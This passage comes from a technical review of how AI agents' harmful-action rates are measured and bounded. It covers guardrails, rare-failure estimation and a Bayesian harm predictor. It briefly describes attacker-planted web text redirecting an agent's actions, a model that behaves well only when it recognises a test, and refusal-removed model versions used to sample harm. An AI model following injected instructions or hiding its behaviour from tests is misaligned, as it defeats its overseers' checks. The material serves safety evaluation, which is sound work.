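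Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply the method to agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian scores each tap, swipe or typed entry before it happens. Low-scoring actions go ahead, and another model looks at the rest and recommends aborting, asking the user or thinking again. To test the system, they wrote 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. According to Feng and colleagues, a user who sets $\alpha$ to 0.01 can be sure that on average no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful.

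That is a little too strong. The loss counts an action only if it is harmful and the agent carries it out, but the average is taken over all *proposed* actions, including blocked ones. If the guardrail blocks nine proposals in ten, a rate of 1% among proposals can be 10% among actions carried out. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) distinguishes these two rates and offers a method that controls the rate among actions carried out. A user who cares about the number of harmful taps the phone makes in a week may be content with the rate among proposals, but should know which rate the guarantee covers.

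### Averages that hide a failing group

An average guarantee can hold while the system fails every time for some group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

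In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study calls in which an agent fills in fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. A web page the agent has read may reasonably influence the body, but text that an attacker planted there should never determine the recipient. They calibrated a guardrail to keep violations across all fields under 10% on average. On one benchmark the overall rate was 2.9%, but the guardrail let through every attacked field that determines where an action goes.

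If a kind of field makes up a share $s$ of all fields, an average limit of $\alpha$ allows a violation rate of up to $\alpha/s$ among fields of that kind. Destination fields made up about 12% of the total, so even a 1% average limit would allow violations in about 8% of them.

Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% limit on destination fields, violations ranged from 0.0% to 0.3% across six language models, while they reached 21.2% under some thresholds that covered all fields together. But the agents did only between 9.4% and 14.9% of the useful work, by the researchers' measure, compared with up to 43% under the looser thresholds. These results come from a risk score computed with access to the attacker's text, which a real guardrail wouldn't have.

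Separate calibration needs enough data of each kind. Even with no losses among $n$ calibration cases, the inequality above requires $1/(n+1) \le \alpha$, so a 1% limit takes at least 99 cases. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 destination fields per model, but at most 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials. They had to pool the credentials with other high-risk fields, which brings back some of the averaging, and violations may well do the most damage in the rarest fields.

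A guarantee for each individual case would be better, but theorems show that no useful one is possible without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate one such result, due to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). A method that guarantees 95% coverage for every individual patient, whatever the distribution of the data, must predict ranges of infinite expected length for almost every patient whose exact combination of features has zero probability of recurring, as happens with continuous measurements. The doctor would have to predict that such a patient's blood pressure could change by any amount, because no finite dataset can rule out that outcomes differ abruptly at exactly that patient's features. By the same reasoning, a guardrail with such a guarantee would have to block nearly every action it hadn't seen before.

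A weaker guarantee doesn't help much. Barber and colleagues consider guaranteeing 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Demanding 99.5% coverage overall achieves this trivially, because even if all the errors fell in one group of that size, its error rate would be at most 5%. They prove that no method can give substantially shorter ranges without further assumptions. More recent work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), still starts from these limits.

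The company can get useful guarantees if it restricts the groups in advance, as Rahman and colleagues did with their kinds of field, but then somebody has to think of the groups. Suppose half a percent of the company's customers have records on an old server that behaves differently, and nobody has noticed. The agent could lose the records on every task involving those customers and still meet a 1% target.

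### How much testing very rare failures need

Three thousand test tasks are affordable for a company that can live with one failure in a thousand. Some systems have to do much better. Civil aircraft designers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what it would take to show that software met such a requirement. If software has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and one knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

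$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for some time without failure therefore has an even chance of running that long again without failure. Testers would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before they could give it an even chance of running for another billion.

In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they run a single copy, or 114 years if they run 10,000.

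Testing the program faster than it runs in service can help, though not for flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the same test would take 16 days for a system that received one input a month, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. The server agent is closer to this slow system, since it handles 500 tasks a day and the company can run many copies at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each answer was correct. To show that the agent fails on fewer than one task in a million, assessors would have to judge three million tasks. At five minutes each, that would take 250,000 hours, or about a year's work for 125 people.

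Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because testers tend to run into the common ones first. Littlewood and Strigini describe the testing of a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached at that point, and by the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so testers had very little chance of finding any particular one. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, and earlier runs without failures are weak evidence about the repaired program.

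The best-known version of this objection concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND in 2016, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its makers would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

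without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the makers would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars about 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, and a few million miles can be enough to bound those.

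Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, but a maker with ten thousand cars on public roads has in effect already released them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the roads. Statistical testing is most convincing when people can tolerate a few of the failures it is meant to measure.

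### Using evidence about the design

All these figures are calculated as if the testers knew nothing about the system except how it did in the test. Engineers usually know more. They may have verified part of the design or built similar systems before. A Bayesian can put this knowledge into the prior, but a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers have grounds for so much detail. When a test produces no failures, the answer can depend heavily on details of the prior chosen for mathematical convenience.

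*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. Strigini, who helped make the classical objection, is one of the paper's co-authors. The engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is below our design goal". Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after the test.

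Let $g$ be the design goal, $\theta$ the engineers' prior confidence that they have met it, and $p$ the larger failure rate that they want to rule out. If the test produces no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $g$, and the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, where an unacceptable system is hardest to catch. For a final confidence of $c$, the number of clean miles or tasks then has to be

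$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues take as their goal a car that is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and ask how far it must drive to show that it is at least as safe as they are. With $\theta = 0.9$ and $c = 0.95$, it needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With $\theta = 0.1$, it needs 476 million. The formula gives about the same distance as Kalra and Paddock's when $\theta$ is one half. So the prior evidence shortens the test only if the engineers begin by thinking it more likely than not that their car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. (The comparison is a loose one, because 95% here is a degree of belief about this car, while Kalra and Paddock's 95% describes how often the test would catch a worse one.)

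Much then depends on how $\theta$ is justified. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in each of $n$ earlier projects. An assessor who starts from ignorance should give it a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding next time, so eight successes would justify a $\theta$ of 0.9. But a project counts as a success only if its car really met the goal, and showing this for one car from its driving record alone would take over 27 billion miles without a death. The new car would also have to be similar to the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity for software.

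Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest a more realistic source in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Many self-driving cars have a separate safety system that can stop the car. This system can be simple enough to work without machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They can also look up how often similar verified systems turned out to have faults after years of use. Zhao and colleagues concede that some reliability targets will still be too high to verify in practice. In the 2019 examples, no amount of clean driving supports a bound below the design goal, because the engineers' statement gives no reason to think the car is better than that.

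The same approach could combine testing with the proofs about permissions that advocates of world models want. Suppose the administrators have verified the server agent's permission layer, and this makes them 90% confident that the agent deletes customer records on fewer than one task in 100,000. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 755 clean tasks instead of 3,000. But a bound on anything a competent reviewer would call harmful must also cover emailing the records to an outsider, and a proof about deletions gives them no reason to be confident that the agent won't do that. They would have to start with a much lower $\theta$. If it were 0.1, they would need about 5,200 clean tasks, more than the 3,000 that the zero-failure bound requires without considering the design.

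## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A company may need to know whether its agent deletes customer records once in a million tasks or once in a billion. It can't find out from 3,000 test tasks, because in either case it will almost certainly see no deletions and get the same upper bound of 0.1% on the deletion rate. Since 2024, researchers have been developing ways to estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs than it would take to see the failure.

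### The problem as Wu and Hilton stated it

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem a formal statement. A model $M$ turns an input $x$, drawn from a distribution $D$, into an output. A formally defined property $C$ returns 1 for outputs that show the behaviour of concern and 0 for all others. The task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

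at a reasonable cost. The obvious estimate is the share of $n$ random inputs for which $C$ returns 1. This works when the true probability is well above $1/n$. When it is well below, the estimate is nearly always zero, and a tester can't tell $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

Wu and Hilton checked their methods on language models small enough to measure the probabilities by brute force. The models had one, two or four layers, and their inputs were random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), with each token drawn independently. The strings came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters and English words. $C$ tested whether the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method then got only 65,536 model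 calls, so plain sampling would average less than one hit even for the most common targets.

### A worked example of importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means drawing from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and correcting for the switch. If a run $x$ has probability $p(x)$ under the real system and $q(x)$ under the substitute, then

$$\Pr_p[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is a failure}]\right],$$

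so each failing run counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure.

Suppose the server agent can lose the customer records in two ways when it gets one particular request. The testers build an unsafe version of the agent that loses the records much more often.

| What happens | Real agent | Unsafe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records survive | 0.9999 | 0.83 | (not counted) |
| Agent deletes them directly | 0.00008 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
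| Agent edits the clean-up script | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

In 500 runs of the unsafe version, the testers should see about 80 direct deletions and 5 edited scripts. Their estimate is then

$$\frac{80 \times 0.0005 + 5 \times 0.002}{500} = 0.0001,$$

which is the real agent's true failure rate. The standard error is about 12% of that rate. Five hundred runs of the real agent would show no failure at all 95% of the time, and the testers would need about 714,000 runs of it to get an equally precise estimate. They don't have to know the table in advance. They need only $p$ and $q$ for the runs they see, and can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities that each version gives to successive tokens.

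Suppose that the real agent also loses the records by a third route, once in every 1,000 runs, but the unsafe version takes that route only once in 100,000. The true failure rate is now 0.0011. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but in 99.5% of them the testers never see the third route and report about 0.0001, one-eleventh of the true rate. In the rest, they usually see it once, count it as 100 failures, and report about 0.2. Plain testing would do better, since 3,000 runs of the real agent would reveal the third route with 95% probability. Importance sampling works well only if the substitute fails in the same ways as the real system, and testers can't easily confirm this for routes they haven't imagined.

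### What Wu and Hilton found, and why it has dated

Wu and Hilton tried two kinds of importance sampling. The first sampled a token more often the more it tended to raise the target's score. The second took a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it could account for combinations of tokens.

They also tried *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't require finding any input that fails. The tester records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would stray far enough to produce the target. The better of the two versions, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion synthetic ones. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which doesn't follow from their being uncorrelated.

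Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD. The other extrapolation method, which fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, barely beat guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton still wanted better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Their example is a model that outputs a 256-bit code, the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is computationally infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of about $2^{-256}$ for the probability of that hash. A search could fail for the same reason on an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password.

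The 2024 ranking is now mainly of historical interest. Its scoring rule couldn't handle estimates of exactly zero, and there were many, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

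Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method based on *splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester finds a threshold that, say, a tenth of samples pass, generates new samples beyond it, and finds the next threshold that a tenth of those pass. Eight steps reach an event with probability $10^{-8}$. They applied this to activations and measured progress by the target token's score relative to that of the highest-scoring other token.

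Whether the new method beat QLD depended on how much an underestimate should cost. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, Wu and Hilton's rule gives a penalty of

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which comes to 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. QLD won under this rule because it errs on the high side. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both errors about equally, their own method won on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. A safety assessor would probably prefer the high estimates. The reference values are themselves shaky at the bottom of the range, since a probability of $10^{-9}$ means about four hits in 4.3 billion samples, with a standard error of about 48%. The sampler can also wander to activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as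 diagnostic evidence and explicitly not as certification.

### Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

In these experiments, all the randomness came from the input. Deployed language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so the same query can produce good responses thousands of times and then a bad one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a query produces a particular bad behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. They wanted to test a few hundred queries and use the results to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands.

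Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$, $-\ln(-\ln Q(n))$ often rises linearly with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger $n$.

In effect, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 query has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for the one-in-10,000 query and $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, for the one-in-100,000 query. Developers could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful answers to forecast harmful answers over many more queries.

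For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Their method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler statistical model, and were too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities being forecast were tiny.

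To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually defined the property as one fixed sentence of instructions for each substance, so the same instructions in other words didn't count. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether the highest probability would pass one half. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability.

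Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their line describes the worst deployment queries only if those queries continue the trend among the ten worst in the test. If one user in a million does something of a different kind, such as pasting in a document with hidden instructions, the ten worst test queries may provide no information about it.

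### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed sentence with a judge, a second model that scores whole answers for harmfulness. They put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

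Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an unsafe version of each model. They found the direction in the model's activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones and partly removed it, which makes the model refuse less often. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they could mix the two at every token or switch back to the original partway through an answer. They picked the settings using a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 answers per request from the unsafe version and weighted them to correct for its difference from the original.

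The results mostly agreed with the 10,000 plain samples. Across the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, a much smaller reduction than in the worked example. The check is weak for rare failures because it excluded every request for which plain sampling had found no harmful answer. An estimate of one in 10,000 is compared with a single harmful answer, and even ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

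Angell and colleagues nevertheless report much smaller estimates. When Phi-4 was asked for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at $5 \times 10^{-12}$. They then had another model reword the request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the estimate for one rewording was $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$. If both figures are right, an ordinary change of wording made a harmful answer 300 million times more likely.

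They also combined their estimates with extreme value theory to forecast the worst of a set of unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But the unseen queries were a random 70% of 7,725 rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the testers had probably seen nearly every request in another wording.

### Splitting without access to the model's insides

Steering requires access to a model's weights, which companies seldom give outsiders. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RARETRAP, a method that needs only prompts and answers. They applied splitting to overlong and repetitive answers, two failures that waste computing power.

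Their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort shows how the numbers combine. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. Among new samples past that length, the longest tenth had at least 1,719, and among samples past *that*, the longest tenth had at least 8,118. Of the samples past 8,118 tokens, 33.5% reached the target of 20,000. The estimate is therefore

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 3.35 \times 10^{-4},$$

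from 3,700 answers. Plain sampling would have produced about one such answer for the same effort.

Splitting needs a score that rises as a run approaches the failure. Answer length is an ideal score, but for the server agent the obvious score, the number of records lost, is zero in almost every run. Somebody would have to define how close the agent is to deleting the database, and a run that took an unforeseen route might score low until the records disappeared.

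Eshra and colleagues also had to choose a prompt distribution. They convert random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using a second, *surrogate* model's representations of tokens. These strings aren't typical of what users write, and changing the surrogate changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore say their figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. They compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four of 42 cases, averaging five runs in each, and all four averages fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. In 16 of the 40 cases with open-weight models, the failure was common enough for 200 plain samples to suffice.

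### Why a lower bound can't show safety

The methods so far produce estimates. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds instead. It treats all possible answers to a fixed prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The model gives the probability of each branch. An oracle, which can be a word list, a classifier or a person, decides whether a partial answer is already harmful. If it is, every continuation counts as harmful too.

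Suppose the search finds a harmful opening of three tokens, with probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1. All answers that begin this way have a combined probability of 0.0001, so the probability of harm is at least that high. If the search then finds a separate harmful opening with probability 0.00002, the bound rises to 0.00012. Nazeri and colleagues use activations to guide the search towards harmful branches, but the bound is valid even if the guidance is poor, because they add up only the harmful branches they have found.

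One test prompt asks for the best ways to rob a bank. For Llama 3.2 3B, the best lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was $1.34 \times 10^{-6}$, which would disprove a claim that the probability is below one in a million. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of about 10%. A reader who sees only the lower bound might think the model is nearly harmless on this prompt, when the true rate could be several per cent.

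A low lower bound may just mean that the search missed most of the harm. In some settings the search found no harmful branches, so the bound was zero, and a lower bound of zero holds for every system, however dangerous. The proofs can therefore justify refusing a safety certificate but never granting one.

In principle, the same tree also gives an upper bound, which is one minus the total probability of all the complete answers known to be harmless. Only complete answers count because an answer with a harmless opening could still become harmful in the next sentence, whereas every answer that begins with a harmful opening is harmful. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 90% at every step. Its most likely 128-token answer then has a probability of $0.9^{128}$, or about 1.4 in a million, so finding that answer harmless lowers the upper bound only from 1 to 0.9999986.

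Even the lower bound is only as meaningful as the oracle. In three of the four experiments, the oracle was a list of three forbidden words or phrases. One flagged answer, to a question about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, named a listed software package after warning that hacking without consent is illegal and unethical. The proof bounds how often the model uses the listed terms, but someone still has to judge whether using them is harmful.

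### Which unspecified failures these methods reach

All six papers fix the property and the source of the prompts before any estimate begins.

| Work | Property and how it is scored | Prompts | Comparison with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Top choice is a given token; read off directly | Eight distributions of independent tokens | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, using $2^{32}$ samples |
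| Jones and colleagues | Set sentence, keyword or multiple-choice answer; mostly from the model's own probabilities | Queries and system prompts written by a model | Worst of up to 90,000 queries |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful, flattering or invented answer; judge model | Fixed queries, one at a time | 10,000 samples per query, so down to about $10^{-4}$ |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Harmful answer; usually a word list | One fixed prompt | Same budget of 1,000 tokens, in which plain sampling found no harmful answer; the lower bound is proved |
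| Eshra and colleagues | Answer too long or too repetitive; a formula | 40-token strings from a surrogate model | Four cases out of 42 |

None of the six tested an agent that uses tools, so applying them to the server agent takes some guesswork. They cover *unforeseen routes* at least in part, because a route that nobody imagined counts once a sample takes it, as in plain testing. But each method samples some routes more heavily than others. An agent steered towards typing delete commands may almost never edit a clean-up script, and the estimate will then leave out most of the risk from the script with no sign that anything is missing.

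The estimate covers *unlisted harms* only if $C$ is broad enough to include them. Wu and Hilton point out that $C$ can be quite broad. It could, for instance, use GPT-4 to check a model's code for bugs. If a judge were asked whether the server agent did anything harmful, it might flag the emailed records. But Angell and colleagues build their unsafe versions from examples of misbehaviour already collected. If those examples contain no leaks, the unsafe agent may leak no more often than the real one, and the leak would then be as hard to find as in plain testing.

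A very low failure rate under $D$ gives some protection against *unmodelled conditions*. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in use as it was under $D$, the failure probability can grow by at most a factor of $k$. With $k = 1{,}000$, a true rate of $10^{-9}$ rises to at most one in a million, while a rate of 0.1%, the lowest that 3,000 clean tests can rule out, could rise to 100%. Wu and Hilton suggest making $D$ wide enough to include every input possible in deployment, partly to catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But if $D$ contains no tasks on the company's new storage system, there is no finite $k$, and the estimate puts no limit on how often the archive command will erase the records.

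## The view that a cautious Bayesian predictor can cover harms nobody wrote down

All the methods for estimating rare failures need someone to specify the property $C$ before the first run. Other researchers want the system to learn from data what people count as harm, and then judge each action as the agent proposes it. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes current tests as spot checks that try to assess a system's overall risk from special cases. He would rather estimate the risk of each action before the agent takes it, while it can still be blocked.

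*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a hypothetical committee of wise people. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the available data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A vote on whether an action is dangerous may go against the member who is right, but the true probability of harm can't be higher than the highest estimate on the committee. In practice the theories aren't equally plausible, so the method ignores those with too little support from the data.

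### Four theories about one email

Suppose someone messages the server agent, asking it to send a file of customer records to the company's auditors at an outside address. Nobody has written a rule about sending records. The guardrail has four theories, which for simplicity differ only over who is asking. A theory's *posterior* is its weight after the guardrail has updated the prior on the data.

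| Who is asking | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The auditors, who will pass the file to a contractor | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| A former auditor with a working account | 0.049 | 0.01 |
| An impostor | 0.001 | 0.6 |

The usual Bayesian estimate is the weighted average, which is about 0.0023. A guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would let the email go.

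The cautious method sorts the theories by posterior, so that $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$, and keeps theory $n$ if

$$p_n \ge \alpha\,(p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n).$$

It then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it kept. With $\alpha = 0.0004$, the impostor theory stays in because 0.001 is more than 0.0004, so the bound is 0.6 and the guardrail blocks the email. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the contractor theory stays in, but the former auditor theory drops out because 0.049 is less than a tenth of 0.999. The impostor theory drops out too, and the bound falls to 0.002.

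A company would like the larger $\alpha$, since it lets the agent get on with its work, but the guarantee depends on $\alpha$ being small. Let $\pi^*$ be the prior weight of the true theory. Proposition 4.5 of the paper states that if $\alpha < \delta\,\pi^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}] \;\le\; \max_{\text{theories kept}} \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{theory}].$$

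If $\pi^*$ is 0.01, then $\alpha = 0.0004$ gives a bound of 60% with just under 96% confidence. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\delta$ would have to be more than 10, so the guarantee is empty. Between these values, the bound is very sensitive to $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.0011$, the impostor drops out and the bound falls to 1%, with about 89% confidence.

The company can't look up $\pi^*$ either, because it doesn't know which theory is true. It has to assume that the true theory started with at least some minimum weight.

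### Why the true theory stays in

The proof shows that data rarely turn against the theory that generated them. Suppose the true theory gives the next observation $z$ the probability $P^*(z)$, while all the theories together, weighted by their posteriors, give it $\bar P(z)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the true theory's posterior by $P^*(z)/\bar P(z)$. The reciprocal of the posterior is therefore multiplied by $\bar P(z)/P^*(z)$, and its average over the observations that the true theory produces is

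$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{\bar P(z)}{P^*(z)} = \sum_z \bar P(z) \le 1.$$

So the reciprocal doesn't rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a quantity *ever* grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If the true theory starts with probability 0.01, its reciprocal starts at 100, and the chance that it ever reaches 2,500 is at most 4%. At that point the posterior has fallen to 0.0004, and the guardrail might drop the true theory.

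The bound holds at every step and for every proposed action at once. It requires no test distribution $D$, and the observations don't have to be independent or exchangeable, so the agent's past actions can influence what it sees next. This is an advantage over testing, because the bound still holds when users start making a new kind of request, as long as the true theory is still on the list.

For independent data, the paper also has a simpler result, Proposition 3.3, which uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. After enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other, so a rival can have a larger product only by assigning a higher probability to harm. The proposition doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the email example, the products are 0.0007, 0.0005, 0.00049 and 0.0006, so the rule picks the theory that the auditors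 are asking and reports that theory's probability of harm, 0.001. This is lower than the plain average, and far too low if the sender is an impostor.

### What "nobody wrote it down" means here

Bengio and colleagues say the developer has to set up a process that produces data about harm, but doesn't have to write down a safety constraint. They leave the design of that process to future work. Later in the paper they assume that somebody has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the posterior represents any ambiguity in the wording. In both cases the predictor needs a source of information about harm, such as labelled incidents, complaints or a written rule.

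Still, the method can do more with a vague rule than a proof over a formula can. Suppose the company's rule is "don't lose customer records", which can be read narrowly, as covering only deletion, or broadly, as also covering leaks. If the logs contain no leaks, both readings predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. A broad reading that starts with a tenth of the narrow one's weight will still have a tenth after a million log entries. A guardrail with $\alpha = 0.0004$ keeps both readings and can block a leak that the rule's author never thought about.

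Only Proposition 4.5 allows for harms nobody wrote down. Proposition 3.3 requires every pair of theories to make different predictions about the data, which excludes pairs that differ only over a harm nobody has yet seen.

However, the same reasoning also gives weight to unreasonable readings. One such reading is that a record is lost whenever it leaves the database, even if a customer has asked for a copy of their own file. If the logs don't rule this reading out, it keeps its weight too, and the agent can't answer the customer. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems. They suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The mentor could rule out this reading by sending a few customers their files.

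### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small game in which a player repeatedly chooses among ten arms of a slot machine. Each arm has some of ten features, which the player can see. The reward is the number of the arm's features that appear on a hidden list, plus random noise. If the reward passes a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise the game ends after 25 rounds, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm. The arms with the most rewarding features are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between a user's profits and safety.

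There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm, and the player often died. It rejected almost everything when $\alpha$ was near 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. More risk brought more reward up to a point, but with a lenient rejection threshold the player eventually died too early to collect it.

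For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious guardrail did about as well as one that used the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the cautious one with a very small $\alpha$, although the game doesn't satisfy that proposition's assumptions.

All 1,024 lists start with equal weight, so $\pi^*$ is 1/1,024. The theorem guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below that, and 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. In a separate run without a guardrail, the bound exceeded the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true probability of 0.5, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger. A company that counted only how often its bound held could easily miss these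 underestimates.

The experiment also included a cheating guardrail, which used the true probabilities. Even with this guardrail, there were many deaths when it allowed risks of up to 10% per round, because a player who takes a 10% risk 25 times dies with probability $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

### Is the true theory on the list?

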